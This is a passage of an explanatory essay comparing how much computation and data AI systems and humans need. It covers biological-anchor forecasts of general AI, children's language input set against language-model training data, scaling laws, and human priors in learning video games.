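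In Yudkowsky's view, the arrival date of general AI depends on the computing power available, what researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power general AI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the first from a graph, but had no graph for the other two. Yudkowsky accepts that knowledge mostly accumulates, so the requirement should fall over time, and an estimate based on today's methods will tend to be too high. He gives the example of someone who, around 2006, added up the computation of all brains before modern humans, got roughly 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that general AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky considered that figure absurdly high even then, because it was the computation needed to build a mind with no idea how to design one.

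Cotra assumed that better algorithms would steadily halve the computation needed every two to three years, but Yudkowsky argues that such a rate can't represent the discovery of a new approach. By his estimate, it implies that the techniques of 2006 could reproduce any AI achievement of 2021 with about 50 times the computation. This is very hard to believe, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks with several layers.

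The comparison with watts is less convincing. Developers have measured how a language model's error falls as its training computation grows, and the relation has held over many factors of ten, so it is reasonable to extrapolate computation for AI. But the relation doesn't show where human ability lies on the curve, and Cotra needed the brain to estimate that. The central lifetime figure didn't mark any obvious threshold, which is some evidence for Yudkowsky on this point.

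Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the anchors useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that they set limits on the date and were never meant to identify it. If developers will be able to afford a crude method by some year, they will probably have found a better one sooner. But even the evolution anchor may not be a safe upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that a computer repeating evolution would have to simulate the animals' environment as well as their brains.

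Karnofsky's defence is also hard to reconcile with the headline date of 2050. If the anchors describe an expensive route that developers will probably improve on, that date should be a late estimate. But Cotra presented it as a median, with general AI about as likely to come after it as before.

### Byrnes's defence of the lifetime anchor

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight for two main reasons. It implied much less training than current neural networks seemed to need. It also implied a good chance that someone could have trained a transformative model in 2019 for the price of AlphaStar, and no company had done so.

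Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, answered that neither reason counts against an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He asked readers to suppose that the brain's intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that someone will eventually understand it. The scaling laws of today's networks would then not apply to it, and no company, however rich, could have used it in 2019.

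He also rejected Cotra's factor of 1,000, because Carlsmith's figure is already the number of operations a computer would need to imitate the brain and so includes the disadvantage of using a computer. Byrnes made the same point with energy. At 5 billion FLOP per joule, his rough figure for the hardware of the time, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain uses. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human-made machines are generally less efficient than living things would count the same inefficiency twice.

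Byrnes thinks the true factor is probably below one. His example is a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a rhythm by circulating a wave of activity. Simulating the circuit requires calculating what each neuron and connection is doing, but a programmer who knows what it is for can replace it with one line of code that uses a sine function. Someone who understood the brain's algorithm could take many such shortcuts.

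On these assumptions, he thought it plausible, meaning a probability above about 25%, that training would cost under $10 million and that large, reliable systems would follow within ten years of the discovery. AlphaStar's training used 10²³ FLOP over 14 days, so 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days at the same rate. He expected one or two full runs to be enough, after many smaller experiments.

Byrnes is right about the double counting if engineers implement the brain's own algorithm, but Cotra was estimating the compute needed to train with the methods of 2020, which may need 1,000 times as much. The training runs since then neither refute nor support Byrnes, because none of them used the algorithm he has in mind. His argument estimates how much compute general AI would need once that algorithm is discovered, but the brain's FLOP/s doesn't indicate when that will happen.

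### How the inputs have fared

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened in the following years. She was fairly close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Her big error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. The research group Epoch AI has since estimated the figure at about three times.

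Cotra's estimate came mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that in 2019 a network could match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less computation, which means the computation needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. But AlexNet's task had become easy by then, and Alexander says later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model.

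The exact rate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, cites three estimates that put the halving time at six to eight months. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a much faster rate, but a critic replied that this estimate depends on a few early models that used computation wastefully, which makes their successors look unusually efficient.

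Forecasters often combine hardware and algorithms into "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. By Alexander's figures, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year, but it actually grew 10.7 times a year. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700. At the higher rate, the 100-million-fold shortfall in the earlier example would close in less than eight years, compared with 20 years at 2.5 times a year.

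Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. With growth of 2.5 times a year, a tenfold error in the FLOP requirement moves the forecast date by two and a half years, compared with one year at 10.7 times. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's result, so her strangest biological assumptions had little effect on it.

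*Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) applied newer data to Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a successor to Cotra's. Davidson's model includes AI's contribution to AI research, and originally predicted that AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. Replacing its assumed growth in effective compute, 2.5 times a year, with a measured rate of about 12 times a year moved the date to late 2034. Crox's final estimate was about 2030. Much of the change came from a second assumption, that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research, although Alexander attributes the 2030 date to the new growth figures. The second assumption lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to measure, so the 2030 date is less certain than the growth rates behind it.

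Alexander also thinks that Cotra's short and long horizons now look wrong, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and he doubts that general AI needs to plan over years. But his evidence is about how long a task a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs for one lesson in training. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token, with shorter periods of practice on longer tasks, can now do hours-long tasks. This suggests that long tasks don't always require long-horizon training, which was one of Cotra's reasons for revising her forecast.

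Alexander's verdict on the dispute with Yudkowsky is mixed. Progress since 2020 has come largely from scaling up and refining the same general approach, which favours Cotra. Yudkowsky seems more likely to be right about the date. He expected general AI well before 2050, because either the current approach would succeed early or researchers would find another. However, Alexander judges Cotra's date by what forecasters now expect, and their forecasts are still untested because general AI has not yet arrived.

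Some newer forecasts rely much less on the brain. The AI Futures Project predicts when an AI will be so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. It estimates the effective compute this requires from the length of the programming tasks AI systems can complete and how quickly that length is growing.

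## Children and language models learning words

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as the central estimate for a human lifetime, but the gap in language data is far wider. Patel's figure of some 200 million tokens for a childhood, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes

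$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210\ \text{million words.}$$

He estimates that frontier models, the most capable of the day, are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so 40 trillion tokens contain as much language as about 140,000 childhoods.

Real children vary widely. Michael Frank, who studies language learning at Stanford University, estimated the range in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). The table compares his figures for humans with those for two language models.

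| Learner | Language received |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million words |
| Five-year-old who hears a great deal | 60 million words |
| Twenty-year-old who heard little and does not read | 30 million words |
| Twenty-year-old who heard a great deal and reads two or three books a week | 400 million words |
| Chinchilla, from DeepMind (2022) | about 1 trillion tokens |
| Qwen 3, from Alibaba (2025) | 36 trillion tokens |

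Qwen 3 received nearly 70,000 times as much language as a keen reader and about 900,000 times as much as a twenty-year-old who heard little speech. Frank points out that even children who hear little speech can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

These ratios don't measure sample efficiency, because Qwen 3 can also write code and answer questions in over 100 languages, which no twenty-year-old can do.

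### Language models on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, has entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. The fourth round kept both limits and added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

The contest's main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical point, as in "the teachers who met Anna were late" and "the teachers who met Anna was late". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

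*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score nearly 90%, and a majority vote among them scores 96%. Later work has not improved much on the best model scores. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest, which used GPT-BERT as a baseline. In the 100-million-word track, the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the winning entry averaged 58.4. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports a gain on BLiMP from 74.7% to 78.2% for a GPT-2 model that learns how to split words into tokens.

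The gap between people and models on basic grammar is small. By the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do. A model trained on twice as many words scores within a few points of an individual adult, and training on trillions more tokens improves its grammar little. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the winners of the first contest did better on its tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens.

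The word limit is looser than it looks, however. Since 2025, entrants may train a model on the same text up to ten times, so it can process a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers had defended repetition by arguing that people can learn again from memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that they gave no evidence for this. GPT-BERT's 2024 entry also took a third of its text from Cosmopedia, which was written by a much larger language model, and the word count excludes that model's own training data.

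Small models also do badly on grammar that is rare in everyday speech. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. Children reliably learn this although they seldom hear such questions. GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words of mostly spoken language did barely better than chance at forming questions, and more data within that range did not help.

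The gap is widest in learning new tasks. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the models with prompts alone but gave up because the models were too poor at in-context learning. They cite research finding that the circuits for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly ten to twenty times the language a child encounters while growing up.

There is only weak evidence that parents provide better training text than the internet does. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia or of conversation with children, although another study found an advantage for child-like text. Sorting the text from simple to complex has not consistently helped. In 2025 the organisers let small models train with feedback from a larger one, a setup that imitates a child's conversations with adults. These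 models generally did worse than those that trained on plain text.

### Models trained on one child's input

Most BabyLM text is not a record of what any particular child heard. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) instead used recordings from head cameras that children aged 6 to 36 months wore at home. It trained separate models on transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families, and others on mixtures of transcripts.

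A GPT-2 model trained on a single family's transcripts scored 55% on average on a simple grammar test where guessing scores 50%. A model trained on all 20 families' transcripts, about 2.8 million tokens, scored 67%. On tests of categories and everyday knowledge, the models scored at or barely above chance. Still, the words the models predicted better tended to be words that children learned earlier.

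Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained each model on 100,000 words from one of 16 children and tested it on new speech from every child's home. The models predicted speech from their own child's home better, by 0.77 bits per word, which means they gave the actual words about 1.7 times the probability on average. About 95% of the advantage came from words missing from a model's training transcripts, which may include names and household terms. A program that only counts which words follow the previous four produced almost the same pattern across children. When the 100,000 words came from 18 children, the models were better at predicting speech from all the homes combined, but their grammar did not clearly improve.

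These models learned from far fewer words than the children had heard. At Frank's estimate of 1,537 words an hour for 12 hours a day, a child hears 100,000 words in less than a week and 2.8 million in five months. The studies show that a standard model learns little from samples of these sizes, but not how much it would learn from all the words a child hears growing up.

### Do children learn faster as they go?

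*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) offers an explanation for part of the gap. He pictures each word as a bucket that gains a drop each time a child hears the word. The child knows the word when the bucket is full. Frank asks whether later drops are larger, meaning that an older child learns more than a younger one from hearing a word once.

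In his formula, the probability that child i says word j at age t is

$$P = \frac{e^{\theta_i(t)-\delta_j}}{1+e^{\theta_i(t)-\delta_j}}, \qquad \theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log\frac{t}{18} + \log H$$

Here δ is the difficulty of the word, θ is the child's ability, and ξ is how efficiently the child learns at 18 months. Age is in months, and H is the number of waking hours in a month, which Frank sets at 365. The important number is κ, the acceleration. Multiplying a child's age by some factor multiplies the odds that the child says the word by that factor to the power κ.

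Suppose the odds are 1 to 20 at 18 months, a probability of about 5%. By 24 months the child has heard a third more language. With κ = 1, each bit of language counts the same, so the odds rise by a third and the probability reaches only 6%. With κ = 12, the odds rise by a factor of (4/3)¹² ≈ 32 and the probability reaches 61%.

Frank fitted the formula to three datasets from the United States, one from Norway and one from Japan, covering 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Parents had marked on a standard checklist which words their child said, at least three times per child. The average κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. A version that fixed κ at 1 fitted far worse, and implied that children wouldn't learn some of the checklist words until age 21. Frank also used earlier checklists to predict the next one for 371 Norwegian children. With five earlier checklists, allowing for acceleration improved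 the prediction for 92% of them.

He also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on transcripts of conversations with children, using 18 amounts of text from half a million to 24 million words. The largest amount is about what a child hears by age three. He then measured how the models' prediction error on each checklist word fell as they got more text, and found κ values around 1. When he applied the same curve-fitting method to the children's words, κ was still far higher.

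The models followed an ordinary scaling law, in which each doubling of their data removed about a fifth of the error that more data could still remove, whatever amount they started from. By Frank's measure, the children's benefit from more data grew with age. He suggests that older children remember better, recognise words faster, and use the words and grammar they already know to work out new words. More talk from parents doesn't seem to explain the change, since the number of words children hear per hour hardly changes with age in the recordings he checked.

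Frank acknowledges that his evidence is a statistical fit and that he didn't intervene to see whether learning would speed up. Parents' reports also mix vocabulary with willingness and ability to talk, since a child may understand "spoon" for months before saying it. Counting age from birth inflates κ, because children say almost nothing for most of their first year. If experience counted only from ten months, the jump in the example would need a κ of about 6, still far above 1.

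A more serious difficulty is that a steep curve doesn't require growing drops. Suppose a child needs to hear a word exactly 100 times and hears it at random moments at a steady average rate. The hundredth time will come at a fairly predictable age, so the probability that the child knows the word will rise steeply around then, even though every drop was the same size. Frank's formula would give this child a κ above 15. A checklist records only whether the child says a word, while a model's surprise can fall gradually, so the comparison may partly reflect how Frank measured each learner.

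He has further evidence that children need fewer exposures for words they learn later. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a visit to the zoo. But the checklists consist mostly of words that small children commonly learn, so they include few rare words that take many exposures. It is plausible that word learning accelerates, but the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

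The result also concerns small models. A large pretrained model can often use a new word correctly after one mention in a prompt, though it must first be trained on a vast amount of text.

### Data from the other senses

A child sees, hears and touches things while learning the words for them, so a count of words leaves out most of a child's data. In a 2024 lecture, LeCun estimated that a child takes in more than 1,000 terabytes of visual data in the first four years, assuming that the 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves each carry 10 bytes a second. That was over 50 times the amount of text used to train a large language model.

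His figure for each fibre was probably too high. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues measured signals in guinea-pig retinas and estimated from them that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or about 10 bits per fibre. The eyes see mostly the same scene, so both together might provide 1.2 times as much information as one. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12, which gives

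$$1.2 \times 10^{7}\ \text{bits/s} \times 2 \times 10^{8}\ \text{s} = 2.4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits} = 300\ \text{terabytes.}$$

Forty trillion tokens take up about 80 terabytes at 16 bits each, but much of that is predictable. If each token carries only about 4 bits of information, the total is 20 terabytes. The child has therefore received 4 to 15 times as much data as the model, which reverses the gap.

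Patel's figure for all the senses, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, gives the opposite result, that the model gets more data than the child. A similar figure comes from counting one picture a second and dividing each into 196 squares, as Dosovitskiy's transformer did. If each square is a token, that makes about 75 billion tokens in 18 years. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens would still have over 500 times as many.

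Both counts are correct. What a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, and nobody knows how much of the retina's signal is new to the child. Frontier models also train on pictures, so a full comparison would have to count those too.

Blind people provide a better test, because someone blind from birth receives none of the 300 terabytes of visual data. If that data were the main reason children learn language from so few words, blind children should need many more words. In a 1985 book, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described blind children who learned language well, with only some early delays. One blind girl used "look" to mean exploring something with her hands. Sight can therefore explain only a small part of the gap in language learning.

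Patel extends the argument to deaf people, saying that those who sign and read take in far less than 200 million tokens of language and are still fully intelligent. He cites no study, and the example is weaker than it seems because sign languages are complete languages, so a child with signing parents may receive as much language as a hearing child. Many deaf children who get little language of any kind in their early years have lasting difficulties with grammar, which suggests that the amount and timing of language matter.

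The evidence from people who are both deaf and blind is striking but limited. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, began to learn words at six when her teacher spelled them into her hand, and later graduated from college. But she had ordinary experience before her loss, could still touch and move things afterward, and received more intensive teaching than most children do. Her case shows that a person can learn a lot from little sensory data, but not that a person could learn without any.

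Adding pictures has not helped small language models much so far. In BabyLM's picture track, half of the words come with images. No entry beat the organisers' own models in 2024 (*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, 2024), and neither did the only entry in 2025. This is weak evidence against the value of sight, because the images were mostly captioned photographs that the organisers supplied in a fixed, preprocessed form, whereas a child watches events unfold and can act on them.

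### What a genome can carry

Evolution could have given children a head start, but the genome limits how much detailed knowledge they could inherit. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four possibilities, so each holds two bits:

$$3 \times 10^{9} \times 2\ \text{bits} = 6 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits} = 0.75\ \text{gigabytes.}$$

Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes uses one byte for each base pair. Only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, though other parts help control when and where cells make proteins. Storing even one bit for each of a brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 17,000 times as much space as storing the genome at two bits per base pair.

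A trained frontier model wouldn't fit in a genome either, but a small language model that has learned a good deal of grammar would, if the genome stored nothing else. Frank's GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which take up 0.25 gigabytes at two bytes each. The smaller GPT-BERT would need about 0.06 gigabytes.

The human genome also has to build the rest of the body, and most of it is much older than language. Chimpanzees don't learn grammar, as Nim's teachers found, and their genome differs from ours in about 35 million single letters. Recording all these differences would take only tens of megabytes, and most of them probably have no effect. Any inherited preparation specific to language must be compact or use abilities that other apes already have.

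The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed this kind of compact preparation, arguing that children couldn't learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born with constraints on what a grammar can be. The question about the barking dog illustrates the idea. A learner could conclude from simple questions that the first "is" moves to the front, or that the "is" of the main clause does. Both rules correctly turn "the dog is hungry" into a question. A child born expecting rules to depend on phrases instead of word order would choose the second rule without hearing the rare sentences that distinguish the two, and the same expectation would help with many other constructions.

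Models trained on transcripts of speech to children tend to follow the word-order rule. This fits Chomsky's argument but doesn't prove it, because the models also lack a child's other experience. Bazin and colleagues conclude only that results from current models haven't refuted his argument.

A 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues gives some idea of how much a prior that contains no language can help a model learn language. Before training a transformer on text, they trained it on 160 million tokens from simulated grids of cells. Each grid changed according to its own hidden rule, which the transformer had to infer to predict the next tokens. It then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a transformer trained from scratch. Training on the grids first also helped more than training first on ten times as many tokens of web text.

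A 1.5-fold gain is tiny compared with a 100,000-fold gap, but evolution had far longer to produce useful priors than Lee's team did. Nobody has measured how many words the human prior saves, so evolution could explain a small or a large part of the gap. Patel adds that evolution can't explain why models still need so many examples of each new skill after pretraining.

### How much data a larger model would save

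The brain's size may also account for part of its sample efficiency. Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, and a brain has about 20 times as many synapses. The formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published with Chinchilla in 2022 lets us estimate how much:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little data.

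Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer can have 1% more parameters and 1% less data for the same computation. The extra parameters lower the second term by α% of its value, and the lost data raises the third by β% of its value. At the best balance these changes cancel:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

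With unlimited parameters the second term vanishes. A smaller amount of data, D′, then gives the same total error if its own term equals the whole of the right-hand side:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found in 2024 that Hoffmann's team had fitted the constants badly, and they published corrected ones. The conclusion barely changes:

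| | α | β | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants (2022) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Corrected constants (2024) | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |

Patel estimates the saving in training data at about tenfold. With the corrected constants, a model of unlimited size trained on a childhood's 200 million words would do only as well as a model that balances size and data and is trained on about 2 billion tokens. Either way, model size accounts for roughly a factor of ten in a gap of 100,000 times or more.

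Unlimited parameters would save more data for models that are small relative to the amount of data they were trained on. Meta trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens each. According to the corrected formula, unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed for the same performance by a factor of 11 for the large version and about 170 for the small one. So someone who compares a child with a small model will blame the model's learning method for a gap that is partly due to its size.

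Extending the formula this far is doubtful. Hoffmann's team fitted it to models with up to 16 billion parameters, and 100 trillion synapses would be over 6,000 times as many. They also trained each model with a single pass over its data, so the formula doesn't cover a learner that goes over the same experience repeatedly. Finally, it predicts error on internet text, not a child's ability to hold a conversation.

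Changing the constants, though, would not make size a full explanation. If α and β were equal, both would have to be about 0.06 for unlimited parameters to cut the data needed by a factor of 100,000, and the measured values are around five times as high. A different way of learning could have a quite different formula, and Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford tested what happens when data is fixed and computation is plentiful, using 200 million tokens, close to the amount of language a person encounters in childhood. With the usual training method, larger models and more passes over the text eventually gave worse results because the models memorised the text. The team prevented this by penalising large parameters about 30 times as strongly as usual, and then averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that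 with unlimited computation this combination would match the usual method with 5 times as much data. That figure already includes the benefit of unlimited model size, so it can't be multiplied by the savings in the table.

Yang and colleagues (2025) instead used computation to produce more text. They trained a model to write a new document on the same subject as an existing one, and added its output to the original data. Question answering improved by up to about 60% as much as it would have with 20 times as much real data. The BabyLM results suggest that computation is useful only with a good method. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the contest limits words and passes through the data but not operations. Still, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relation between computation and scores in the text-only tracks.

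Known methods of using more parameters and computation therefore reduce the data needed by a factor of perhaps five to ten for a model that already balances the two well. That still leaves a gap of at least 7,000 times between the data used by Qwen 3 and by a person. Some of the remaining text taught the model facts, programming and languages that no one person knows, and there is no human word count to compare with that text.

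## People and learning programs playing unfamiliar video games

Researchers can measure experience with a video game more easily than a child's experience of language, because they can have a person and a program play the same game for the same number of hours and compare their scores. Atari games became the standard test after DeepMind's program DQN learned to play dozens of them from only the picture and the score.

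DQN and most later game-playing programs use reinforcement learning. At first the program acts almost at random. It then adjusts its parameters so that actions that tended to lead to reward, such as points, become more likely.

A program can need a huge amount of play to learn a game. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional who played five games a day would need 11,500 years to play as many games as AlphaZero did in training. People reach a reasonable level in simple video games within minutes, perhaps because they have a better way of learning or because they already know a great deal about how such games work.

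### Taking away what people already know

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on earlier knowledge by changing a game's appearance but not its underlying structure. The player had to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

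| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of the objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Textured background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
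| All these visual cues hidden at once | about 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did so. The blocks still stood out from the background, though, and people went to see what they did. Hiding them among decoys removed this clue and nearly doubled the time again. The most valuable prior was therefore the very general assumption that a distinct object is worth investigating.

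When every visual cue was hidden, players died about 40 times instead of three and moved almost at random. Many gave up even though Dubey's team more than doubled the pay, and many who finished said they did so by memorising the game.

To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, the team tested a reinforcement learning program that received an extra reward for exploring things it could not yet predict. The full game was too hard for any such program, so they used a smaller game. Replacing objects with blocks, adding decoys and disguising the platforms made no significant difference to the program, because it had started with no information that keys open doors or that ladders are for climbing. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which has a built-in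 tendency to treat similar patterns similarly. Their averages include only successful runs, so they might not reflect a change that made the program fail more often.

People also finished a small game of this kind in about 3,000 inputs, while the program needed about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. With new textures, people needed 6,500 inputs, which cut the ratio to about 600. Hiding every cue in the larger game slowed people by a factor of 11. If it slowed them as much in the small game, the program would still need about 120 times as many inputs as people.

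That remainder may come from a better way of learning, but people still had some priors, such as knowing that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. They probably also expected a game to have a goal. Turning gravity sideways or reversing the controls, with everything else visible, raised the average time to about three minutes. Dubey and colleagues also built a version that hid the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They found it extremely hard to finish despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times, but gave no completion times for it.

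Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the robot had to reach the princess, and ended the game by going straight to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it came across prizes hidden in the empty space. Players of the altered games may likewise have spent some of the extra time giving up wrong assumptions, so their times don't show exactly how long someone with no assumptions would take.

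### Giving a program what people already know

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built human-like priors into a program called EMPA, which they describe in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games, in which every object was a plain coloured block for both people and programs.

EMPA starts with the assumptions that a game contains different kinds of objects, that each kind moves in a certain way, and that something may happen when two objects touch. Some objects may chase or avoid others, and the player wins or loses when all the objects of some kind are gone. EMPA infers the rules of a particular game by comparing possible sets of rules with what happens on the screen, and it uses the most probable set to simulate the results of its actions. If it has no record of two kinds of objects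 touching, it plans a way to bring them together to learn what happens.

These assumptions greatly reduce what EMPA has to learn. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules, but

$$\log_2(3.6 \times 10^{37}) \approx 125,$$

so 125 perfectly chosen yes-or-no observations could in principle identify the right one. A few hundred actions can plausibly supply that much information. A neural network that starts with random parameters doesn't know that there are objects at all.

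Tsividis's team measured learning efficiency as

$$\frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}.$$

In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA learned it as fast as the median person and won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, for a score of at least 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. An improved version of DQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won a third, for a score of at most 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032. EMPA's score was therefore over 1,500 times higher. Part of this gap comes from the formula, which counts completed levels twice and so greatly lowers the score of a program that gets stuck.

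EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. The improved DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

EMPA updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, a standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. A well-known learning method can therefore match people at these games if it starts with the right ideas, which suggests that much of the human advantage lies in these starting ideas, or priors. The program also has to use its ideas to decide what to do. When the team replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with largely random moves, or weakened its planning, EMPA failed about as often as the improved DQN.

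In an online discussion with Byrnes, one participant objected that EMPA is not a deep-learning system, so it is no evidence that deep learning is inefficient. Another answered that it is evidence about people. If ordinary learning methods match people when given informative priors, and people do badly when an experimenter disables their priors, then the human method of learning may not be so special.

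The reply is persuasive, but EMPA had advantages that people did not. Its possible rules came from the language programmers used to write the games, and it received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. The game also paused until EMPA moved, while people had to play in real time. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may work less well where the program's assumptions don't fit the world as closely. EMPA's results show that strong priors are enough for fast learning in these games, but they leave open whether people learn quickly for the same reason and how a neural network could acquire such priors from experience.

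### Planning inside a learned model

EMPA also plans ahead, which DQN does not. DQN is model-free, meaning that it learns which actions tend to earn points without learning to predict their results. A model-based program learns to predict the results of its actions and can use those predictions to compare actions before taking one. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) suggests that people do something similar, because a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could probably switch to a new goal with little or no extra practice. For example, someone who knows how the game works can lose on purpose, but a program that has learned only which actions earn points needs new training to do so.

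EfficientZero, the program that Ye's team built, has no prior knowledge of objects and learns its model of the game from the screen. One neural network turns the picture into a compact list of numbers. Another takes that list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and the reward. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates how much reward will follow. Before each move, the program tries out actions in this model and chooses one that leads to good results.

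The model also lets the program learn more from each step. The reward is one number, often zero, but EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next situation with what actually happened, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from. It avoids some needlessly hard predictions by predicting the total reward over a stretch of time instead of the reward at each moment. In Pong, for example, it is hard to predict the exact frame on which a player will lose a point, but easy to see that a player who stands still will soon miss the ball.

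### Two hours of Atari

The usual test for such programs is Atari 100k, which gives a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. The program holds each action for four frames, so it gets 400,000 frames, or about 1.9 hours of play. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) traces the test to Kaiser and colleagues in 2020 and gives the formula that puts different games on one scale:

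$$\text{score relative to people} = \frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

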